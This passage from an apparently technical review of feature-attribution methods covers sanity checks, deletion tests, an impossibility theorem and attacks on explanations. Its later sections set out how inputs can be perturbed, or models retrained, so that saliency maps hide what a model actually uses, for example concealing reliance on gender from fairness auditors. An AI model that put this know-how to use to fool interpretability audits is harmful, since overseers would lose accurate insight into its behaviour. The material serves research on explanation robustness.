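Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, kept the function the same and looked for changes in the attribution. A neuron in the first layer computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is its list of weights and $b$ its bias. Suppose someone adds a fixed vector $m$ to every input and subtracts $w \cdot m$ from the bias:

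$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

The neuron outputs the same value as before, so the outputs of all later layers are unchanged. The gradient is also unchanged, but gradient times input now multiplies each component of it by $x_i+m_i$ instead of $x_i$.

Suppose a neuron with weights (2, 1) and bias 0, followed by a ReLU, receives one black and one white pixel, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. Recoding black as −1 and white as 0 adds $m=(-1,-1)$ to the input, so the bias must rise to 3 to keep the output the same.

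| | Original coding, $x=(0,1)$ | Shifted coding, $x=(-1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients from black | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives different attributions for the two codings because zero is a black image in one and a white image in the other. Each attribution is correct for its baseline, so the mistake is using zero without checking which image it represents. Gradient times input has no baseline setting, so users cannot correct it this way.

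Kindermans and colleagues made the same change of coding on MNIST, using a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons that reached 98.3 per cent accuracy in both versions. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each gave the same maps for both versions, while the maps from gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation changed. Integrated Gradients maps changed with a zero baseline but not with a black one, and SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

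A black baseline doesn't protect Integrated Gradients against every shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform value, the pattern appeared in the maps for every baseline they tried. With a shift based on a hand-drawn cat, the maps showed a cat as the reason for recognising a digit. PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected. To manipulate the maps this way, someone would need control over both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases, which a system's owner has.

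By the same algebra, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions under any constant shift if the user knows about the shift and applies it to the baseline too, since $(x+m)-(x'+m)=x-x'$. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to undo the shift, but warn that other transformations could still cause problems. They also point out that a person would notice a cat in an image but might miss a similar manipulation of audio or text.

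| Method | Random weights | Random labels | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Desired result* | *Changes* | *Changes* | *Stays the same* |
| Gradient | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, digit still highlighted | Stays the same |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on baseline and shift |

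### Disputes over the weight test

Only the plain gradient gives the desired result in every column, but later work makes this less impressive than it looks.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task distorts the weight test. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A correct map for a trained network should probably highlight that digit, and an untrained network may respond to it as well. Similar maps would then reveal nothing about the explanation method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both the weights that training produces and the images used for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

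$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(A(x; M_t) - A(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $A(x;M_t)$ is the attribution for a network trained on task $t$, and $A(x;M')$ is the attribution for a random network. The original test uses only natural tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld built artificial tasks in which the relevant region was known. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each input was a pair of photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In their example maps for the paired photos, Guided Backpropagation focused on the relevant photo when the network was trained but covered both when it was untrained. These examples are enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights. The original finding still stands for ordinary photo classification, where the map may look the same whether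 or not the network has learned anything.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found a more basic problem with using the randomisation test to rank methods. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do poorly on it, but they clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how much the prediction fell.

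One reason is that the weight test rewards noise. The formula for structural similarity contains the covariance of the two maps. If one map is random, the covariance is about zero, and the similarity in a window is at most about

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

With variances of 0.05 and $C_2=0.001$, the score is 0.01, which is almost perfect even though the map contains no information. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

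The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no set of random weights above them can make the output respond to it. A correct explanation should then give the patch a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another group with the same number of activations. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, if the strong group's contribution to a neuron is positive, the weak group's contribution will match it under random weights at most about 6 per cent of the time.

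Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals and the explanations barely changed. This was the correct behaviour, but it would score badly on the test. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they advise using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

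Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two variants of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) and reported that both were more reliable than the original. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops them further. Smooth MPRT averages the explanations over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT measures how much the explanation's entropy, or disorder, rises when the whole network is randomised, instead of comparing maps. A map of pure noise should score low on this variant, since it is about equally disordered before and after.

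Researchers still use the original test. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the maps lose their structure as soon as the first layer in the sequence is randomised, whether the sequence starts at the top or the bottom. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer type of image network and finds more similarity by ordinary (Pearson) correlation than by rank correlation. Both papers treat low similarity as evidence that the maps reflect the model. Binder and colleagues' result implies that low similarity is evidence only that the maps depend on the weights, and only if the method itself adds no randomness.

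### Deleting and inserting features

The other main family of tests changes the input rather than the network. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces the highest-scored features step by step and records the probability of the original class. A steep fall suggests that the features mattered. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the highest-scored features, so a steep rise suggests the same. The score is usually the area under the probability curve.

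Deleting a pixel means replacing its value, and the result depends on the replacement. Suppose a class score is $0.5a + 0.3(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are pixel values, with 0 for black and 1 for white. If the input has $a=1$ and $b=0$, the score is 0.8, and both pixels contribute to it.

| Fill-in | Fall after deleting $a$ | Fall after deleting $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
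| White (1) | 0 | 0.3 |

An explanation that ranks $a$ first scores better with black, and one that ranks $b$ first scores better with white, even though the model, the input and both explanations are unchanged.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, measured how much this affects real comparisons. They applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods on 2,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 smaller images from CIFAR-10. For the faithfulness metrics, they replaced deleted pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random value. For patch-by-patch deletion, the rankings of methods agreed well across these replacements, with Kendall correlations above 0.85, but for pixel-by-pixel deletion some correlations were below 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 means that two rankings put about 60 per cent of pairs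 of methods in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

They also included three fake explanations: random noise, an edge filter and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three near the bottom. On ResNet-50, both deletion metrics ranked random noise highly, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt a network's output wherever they fall. The weight test also ranked random noise highly, as Binder and colleagues' analysis predicts.

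A picture with hundreds of black dots lies far from the data manifold, the region of input space that contains realistic data. The network was not trained on such pictures, so a fall in probability may reflect the unusual input more than the missing evidence. Binder and colleagues reduced this problem by using patches from a blurred copy of the image, though they concede that occlusion tests are imperfect too. Another option is to retrain the network on inputs with the features already removed, but the score then applies to the retrained network rather than the original. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

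### An impossibility theorem

Better tests would not remove every difficulty, because some attributions lack the information users want. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider questions about what happens near a given input, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Each question concerns how the output changes as one feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value.

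The theorem covers methods that are both complete, as defined earlier, and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the interval of interest, as is normally the case with a black image. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

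The proof uses the freedom to change the model away from the input. With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(x)-f(x')$, whatever happens in between. Take $x=1$, baseline 0 and $\delta=0.1$, and compare two models:

- The first is $f(x)=x$, which rises everywhere.
- The second rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.1 at $x=0.9$, and then falls with slope −1, passing through 1 at $x=1$.

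Both models have an attribution of 1. A small increase in the feature raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. A third model could be flat near $x=1$ and still have an attribution of 1, and a fourth could be steep there and have an attribution of 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

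They state the result in terms of a user who tries to distinguish two local behaviours from the attribution alone. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user correctly keeps that hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that the user correctly rejects it. For every complete and linear method,

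$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better. This is a worst-case result, like a security property, so it doesn't mean that every Integrated Gradients map is misleading. The theorem concerns only complete and linear methods and questions about local behaviour, though Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

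Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case occurs in trained networks, using ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They determined the correct answers by moving single features up or down by as much as 10 per cent of their range. In almost all experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing, both at finding which direction of change raises the output and at detecting whether a feature affects it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

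The theorem does not rule out several uses of these methods. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour. For a small enough change to the input, the gradient reliably separates features that affect the output from those that barely do. Integrated Gradients can still divide the difference in output from a baseline among the features, as it was designed to do.

To answer a specific question about a model's behaviour near one input, a user can also query the model directly at many nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, ten pixels contain a possible watermark, and the output can change no faster than the input. About 20,000 queries are then enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent, with more than 90 per cent sensitivity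 and no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features examined together, so the approach is practical only when the user suspects a few features.

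## Small input changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction

Unlike those tests of correctness, tests of consistency often include an attacker who tries to deceive the user. The attacker usually changes the input in a way that alters the explanation but not the prediction. Baniecki and Biecek trace the first such attack to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017). One of the paper's motivating examples is a doctor who uses the region highlighted by a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second image looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights a different region, the doctor may take the sample from the wrong place.

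### Moving the map away from the original

The attacker in these experiments has white-box access and may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 255. Among the images within that limit that keep the predicted class, the attacker looks for the one that best meets one of three objectives:

- The top-k attack lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest.
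- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the scores inside a region that the attacker has picked.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested these attacks on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, using 512 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly. They attacked the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. For comparison, they also randomly added or subtracted $\varepsilon$ at every pixel.

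The random noise alone changed the explanations a lot. With changes of size 8, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance. The maps kept their overall shape, however, which is consistent with the earlier warning that top-k overlap counts a highlight shifted by one pixel as a miss.

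The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered the overlap and the rank correlation by similar amounts, and much further than random noise of the same size did. The mass-centre attack changed the maps most visibly, and the distance the centre moved matched the visual impression better than overlap or rank correlation did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack, but it was still vulnerable. In a targeted attack on a picture of a trailer truck, the highlight moved to a cloud above the truck with all three methods. The attacks left the model's probability for its prediction roughly unchanged, so a user could not have detected them from the prediction.

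A side experiment compared the effects of random noise and a deliberate attack on influence functions, which score training images instead of pixels. It used 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. With random noise of about size 10, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the original ones. An attack of size 8 left the scores essentially uncorrelated with the originals, and on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

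### Reproducing a chosen map

An attacker can also decide what the new explanation will look like. In the opening example of Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, the altered picture produces a saliency map that contains the words "this explanation was manipulated". The attack searches for an input $\tilde{x}$ close to $x$ that makes the following sum small:

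$$\|A(\tilde{x})-A^{t}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(\tilde{x})-g(x)\|^2$$

Here $A^t$ is the target map and $g$ is the list of the network's outputs for all classes. The term with $A^t$ moves the explanation towards the target, the term with $g$ keeps the outputs nearly unchanged, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Keeping every output nearly unchanged is stricter than keeping the predicted class, so even a monitor that compared all the class probabilities before and after the attack would find almost no difference.

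Dombrowski and colleagues tested six methods on VGG-16 with ImageNet: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. For each method they made 100 attempts with randomly chosen pairs of pictures, using the map of one picture as the target for the other. Every altered picture kept its predicted class, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets by structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error. The attack succeeded even against PatternAttribution, which had withstood the constant shifts of Kindermans and colleagues. Completeness did not protect Integrated Gradients, because the attack works on maps rescaled to a sum of 1, so only how the total is divided among pixels matters.

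The attack worked about as well against the gradient on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121). All of these networks are old designs, but researchers still use the attack as a test. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) applies a targeted, logit-preserving attack to five of the same six methods, leaving out PatternAttribution. In its example, the maps from these five methods lose the evidence for a goldfish, while a newer method, SRD, retains it.

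Both the 2017 and the 2019 attacks require full knowledge of the network, which later attackers managed without.

### Why the gradient can turn while the output stays put

For a small step $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the gradient cannot be attacked at all. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore looked at the simplest non-linear case, a weighted sum passed through a curved function, $S = q(w\cdot x)$. The relative change in the score of feature $i$ is

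$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot\delta)$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and $d$ entries of equal size. If every feature changes by $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, most of the changes cancel and $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$. An attacker who matches the signs to those of $w$ gets $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. This is about 55 times the effect of random signs for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and nearly 390 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 images were in fact harder to attack than ImageNet ones, though the networks also differed.

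This model explains why an attack changes the explanation more than random noise does, but not how an attack changes the ranking of the features. The right-hand side is the same for every feature, so all the scores grow or shrink together and their ranking does not change. In this model, the direction that changes the explanation most also changes the prediction most. Changing the ranking requires at least two competing parts of the network.

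#### A corner in two dimensions

The smallest example is the larger of two numbers:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

For example, a detector might output the strength of whichever of two warning signs is stronger. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), the output is also 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by only 0.01 switches the explanation from the first sign to the second.

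The Integrated Gradients attribution from the baseline (0, 0) also reverses, from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), because the straight line to each input stays on one side of the kink. From the baseline (0.5, 0), the two attributions are almost the same, at (0.50, 0) and (0.48, 0.02). The consistency of Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the baseline as well as the model.

The inputs with an output of 1 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to a line of equal output, because moving along the line doesn't change the output. The two inputs lie on either side of the corner, so their gradients are at right angles to each other, which causes the reversal.

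Curvature measures how fast the perpendicular turns per unit of distance along a surface. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, for example, so a tight bend has a high curvature. Adding up the turning along a route gives at most the highest curvature times the length of the route. For the gradient scaled to length 1, written $n$, Dombrowski and colleagues obtain the bound

$$\|n(x)-n(\tilde{x})\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(x,\tilde{x})$$

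where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the highest curvature nearby and $d_S$ is the length of the shortest route along the surface of equal output. On a strongly folded surface that route can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two inputs that look alike may have very different gradients.

At a corner the curvature has no limit and the bound excludes nothing. To get a finite value, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with the softplus function, which rounds the corner off:

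$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

As $\beta$ increases, the activation's wide, gentle bend sharpens towards that of the ReLU. The highest curvature, $|\lambda_{\max}|$, is provably at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. This constant increases as the gradient gets smaller, so the guarantee is weak where the network is nearly flat. With $\beta=10$, the two gradients in the example become about (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525). The highest curvature is about 7.1 and the distance is about 0.014, which limits the gradient's turn to about 0.10 radians. The actual turn is also about 0.10 radians, so this limit is nearly exact here.

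In general, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so high curvature allows a successful attack but doesn't prove that one exists. The theorem also applies only to the gradient, and only to inputs with exactly the same output for the predicted class.

A simpler bound in Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, drops the condition on the output. If the size of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the distance between the inputs. This is the Lipschitz bound from the definition of consistency, with $K=H^*$. For the example, $H^*=\beta/2$:

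| Version of $f$ | Output at both inputs | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Distance between gradients | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.000 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | None |
| $\beta=100$ | 1.003 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| $\beta=10$ | 1.064 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| $\beta=1$ | 1.688 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.007 | 0.007 |

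The table also shows two drawbacks of smoothing. The output moves away from the true value of 1, so the gradient is that of a function increasingly different from the original. The ranking still reverses in every row, so smoothing doesn't help an analyst who reads only the top feature.

#### Smoothing on real networks

Dombrowski and colleagues did not change the network that makes the prediction and used softplus only to compute the explanation, with $\beta$ around 1. When they lowered $\beta$ for manipulated pictures, the original maps reappeared. An attacker who knows about the defence can target the smoothed explanation directly, so they also tried 100 such attacks. The resulting maps resembled their targets less than in attacks on the unsmoothed explanation, although the changes to the pictures were as large or larger.

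For a network with one layer, they proved that softplus smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and nearly normal noise. In deeper networks the two methods' maps only look similar, but softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. With small $\beta$, the gradient maps also resembled those from Guided Backpropagation. This is not clearly an improvement, because Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights.

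Later tests partly support smoothing. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) repeated both kinds of attack on ResNet-50, with changes of size 2 to 16. Gradients averaged over noisy copies were more robust than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on most measures. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), averaging improved both top-k overlap and rank correlation for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It made little difference to networks already trained to resist such attacks, and it did not always improve the two measures. The reversed rankings in the table show how this can happen.

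### Ordinary noise and compression

Even without an attacker, random noise can alter explanations more than predictions. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the pixel range to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy fell only mildly, but the correlation between the explanation maps before and after fell much faster. *eXIAA* (2025) similarly observes that a network's robustness to noise does not seem to carry over to its explanations.

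Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared an attack with disturbances that are common in hospitals. They tested eight networks and ten explanation methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They ran a white-box top-k attack, which could change each pixel by at most 2 on the 255-point scale, on 100 images per method. On all test images, they reduced the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise, a grainy pattern from sensors. The table gives the structural similarity between the explanation maps before and after each change for skin photographs on ResNet-50, where 1 means no change.

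| Method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| *Accuracy of the network* | *0.91* | *0.90* | *0.77* | *0.73* |

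For the first four methods, JPEG compression changed the maps about as much as the attack did. The same was true of the gradient on the other two datasets, where its scores were 0.30 under attack and 0.33 under JPEG for retinal scans, and 0.31 and 0.33 for X-rays.

The attack could still be worse than compression, because it had to stay within a very small limit and leave every prediction unchanged, while the ordinary disturbances had to do neither. Compression cut the accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77, so some of the new maps explain a different diagnosis and should differ from the originals. Lower contrast is the fairer comparison because it left the accuracy almost unchanged, but it still reduced the gradient's similarity score to 0.36.

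Testing Grad-CAM with ordinary disturbances does not show how stable its explanations are under attack. Their similarity to the originals was 0.92 under lower contrast, but 0.53 when an attacker made changes too small to see. A hospital that tested only with lower contrast might well call Grad-CAM stable.

SmoothGrad scores almost the same in every column, and Repetto and colleagues rate it the most robust method for convolutional networks. But the scores may be flat because SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise in each run, which could account for much of the gap between 0.62 and 1. Comparing two runs on an unaltered image would show how much of the gap comes from this noise.

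How the methods rank also depends on the measure. Repetto and colleagues introduced one that blurs both maps slightly before comparing how their scores are spread over the image. On this measure, the gradient gets 0.75 under attack and Grad-CAM gets 0.58, which reverses their order in the table. Gradient maps tend to have scores scattered over the whole image, so two of them may agree on this measure without highlighting the same details.

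In one result for transformers, a newer network design, the attack instead changed the explanation less than compression did. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, kept a similarity of 0.95 under attack on skin photographs with the ViT model, but only 0.76 after compression. This result doesn't show whether the explanation is hard to manipulate within the small limit or the search failed to find a damaging image.

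### Fault of the explanation or of the model

Ghorbani and colleagues argued that the explanation maps for the original and altered inputs differ because the network itself is fragile, and that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both inputs. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) reports that researchers disagree on this point. Some treat instability as a defect of the explanation method to be repaired, while others attribute it to models that really do behave abruptly. Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar disagreement over whether to defend against attacks by patching the explanation methods or by improving the models.

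The example with two warning signs fits neither position well. At the input (1.00, 0.99), (1, 0) is the correct derivative, but it describes the model only within a distance of about 0.01. If $x_1$ drops to 0.5, the output falls by just 0.01, because $x_2$ then determines the output. The model isn't erratic either, since its output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. As with saturation, the gradient gives a very local description when the user wants to know something broader.

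*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation methods, arguing that existing tests confuse a method's weaknesses with the network's, because two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel led the network to misclassify about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 led it to misclassify 85 per cent. The paper therefore proposes comparing attributions only between inputs that are close together and have similar logits for the predicted class. A generative network produces these inputs, and the score is the average distance between attributions over them.

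Matching the logits removes one source of confusion, but explanation methods can still fail when the logits match. The two inputs in the example have exactly the same output, and the outputs for Dombrowski and colleagues' altered pictures are within about 0.001 of those for the originals. Both cases would meet, or very nearly meet, the new criterion for similar inputs, yet the explanations still disagree. An average is also the wrong statistic for assessing a security property.

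Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, offer a way to locate the problem instead. They divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. If the explanation and the internal representation both jump, the model is at least partly responsible. In the example, the value inside the ReLU moves only from 0.01 to −0.01 while the gradient reverses, so all three ratios are huge. (The change in the output is zero, so that ratio needs a small floor to be defined at all.)

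If the explanation method is at fault, a developer can meet a consistency requirement by smoothing the explanation and leaving the model alone. If the model is at fault, smoothing may hide something the user should know. With $\beta=1$, for instance, the smoothed gradient at (1, 0) gives $x_2$ a score of 0.27, although $x_2$ would have to rise by 1 before it affected the real output. A developer whose model is at fault would do better to retrain it so that its output surface bends less. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) limits smoothing further by requiring that an attribution change markedly when an attack alters the decision.

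The evidence suggests that both the explanation method and the network affect how easily an explanation can be manipulated. Smoothing the explanation made it harder to manipulate without any change to the network. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues got more stable maps from the same explanation method by changing how they trained the network.

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) make the same case with chest X-rays. They trained three networks to almost identical performance and compared each network's explanation maps from an early and a late stage of training, using 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages. They scored each pair of maps by dividing the area both highlight by the area at least one highlights. They used two explanation methods, both related to Grad-CAM.

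| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 looks most stable with Grad-CAM++, while ResNet50V2 ranks last with both. These figures measure drift during training, not the effect of small input changes, so they support the argument about attacks only by analogy. Elangovan and Ting warn that a company could report whichever method makes its model look most stable, and they want regulatory submissions to name the attribution method behind any claim of stability.

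## Retrained models whose gradients misreport what the model uses

A company that wants a flattering explanation can choose a convenient explanation method, or it can retrain the model until a standard method produces the explanation it wants. Retraining leaves the inputs and most predictions unchanged. An auditor may have the real weights and a correctly computed gradient and still be misled about what the model uses. This is a failure of correctness, and the attacker is the model's owner or supplier.

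### Retraining against the saliency map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex, and who hides the bias instead of removing it. To test whether this could work, they took three trained ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and continued the training with an extra penalty computed from the saliency map. They tried four objectives:

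- The location objective makes the map highlight the frame of the picture, whatever the picture contains.
- The top-k and mass-centre objectives are those of Ghorbani and colleagues, now applied to the model instead of the picture.
- The swap objective exchanges the maps for two classes, African elephant and fire engine, on composite pictures that contain both.

Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Unlike an attack on a single picture, the retraining changed the maps of pictures that the attacker had never seen. Heo and colleagues set thresholds by experiment for how close a map had to come to the objective to count as fooled. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 validation images whose maps met the threshold for the location objective. All maps come from a late layer of the network.

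| Network | Method in the penalty | Grad-CAM fooled | Layer-wise relevance propagation fooled | Gradient fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Relevance propagation | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | Relevance propagation | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | Relevance propagation | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |

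The effect often carried over from relevance propagation to the gradient, but rarely from Grad-CAM to relevance propagation. An auditor who compares several methods might therefore notice a disagreement, though methods also disagree on models that have not been manipulated. The DenseNet121 figures for the gradient need some caution because the criterion compares a map only with the target, not with the original map, so some of those maps could have been close to the target before the retraining.

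Swapping the maps of two classes was harder. Retraining VGG19 against relevance propagation swapped them in about 95 per cent of 200 test images. The swap worked in about a third of images on ResNet50 and almost never met the threshold on DenseNet121.

These results would prove little if the retraining had also changed what the networks use, because a map highlighting the picture frame would be correct for a network that relied on the frame. Heo and colleagues checked this with a deletion test on DenseNet121, after a top-k attack on Grad-CAM. When they deleted pixels in the order of the original map, the original and retrained networks lost confidence almost identically. When they followed the manipulated map, both networks lost less confidence than with a random order. Deletion tests have the weaknesses described earlier, but both networks received the same damaged pictures, which makes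 the comparison fairly convincing. The retrained network still used the old regions, although its map highlighted others. However, they ran this check on only one of their combinations.

Heo and colleagues could not easily expose the manipulation. Adding random noise to the weights affected the original and retrained networks in much the same way, and the false maps remained. A network trained to resist adversarial examples could also be manipulated. Grad-CAM was manipulated even though it passes the weight-randomisation test, so passing that test does not protect a method. SmoothGrad was the most resistant. Producing a convincing false map from it reduced top-5 accuracy by around 10 per cent, which an auditor would notice.

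### Hiding a sensitive feature

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) retrained the sort of model a fairness auditor might examine. They used four datasets of personal records: Adult (income), German (credit), Bank (marketing) and COMPAS (reoffending), and chose sensitive features in each, such as gender, race or age. The retraining penalised the average size of the derivative of the training loss with respect to one sensitive feature, which flattened the model in that direction at every training example.

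In the Adult data, the importance of gender fell sharply under all six explanation methods tested. The table ranks features from 0 (most important) to 13 (least important), and its figures are averages over ten networks, each with five hidden layers.

| Method | Mean rank of gender before | Mean rank after | People with gender in the top five before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
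| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3 |
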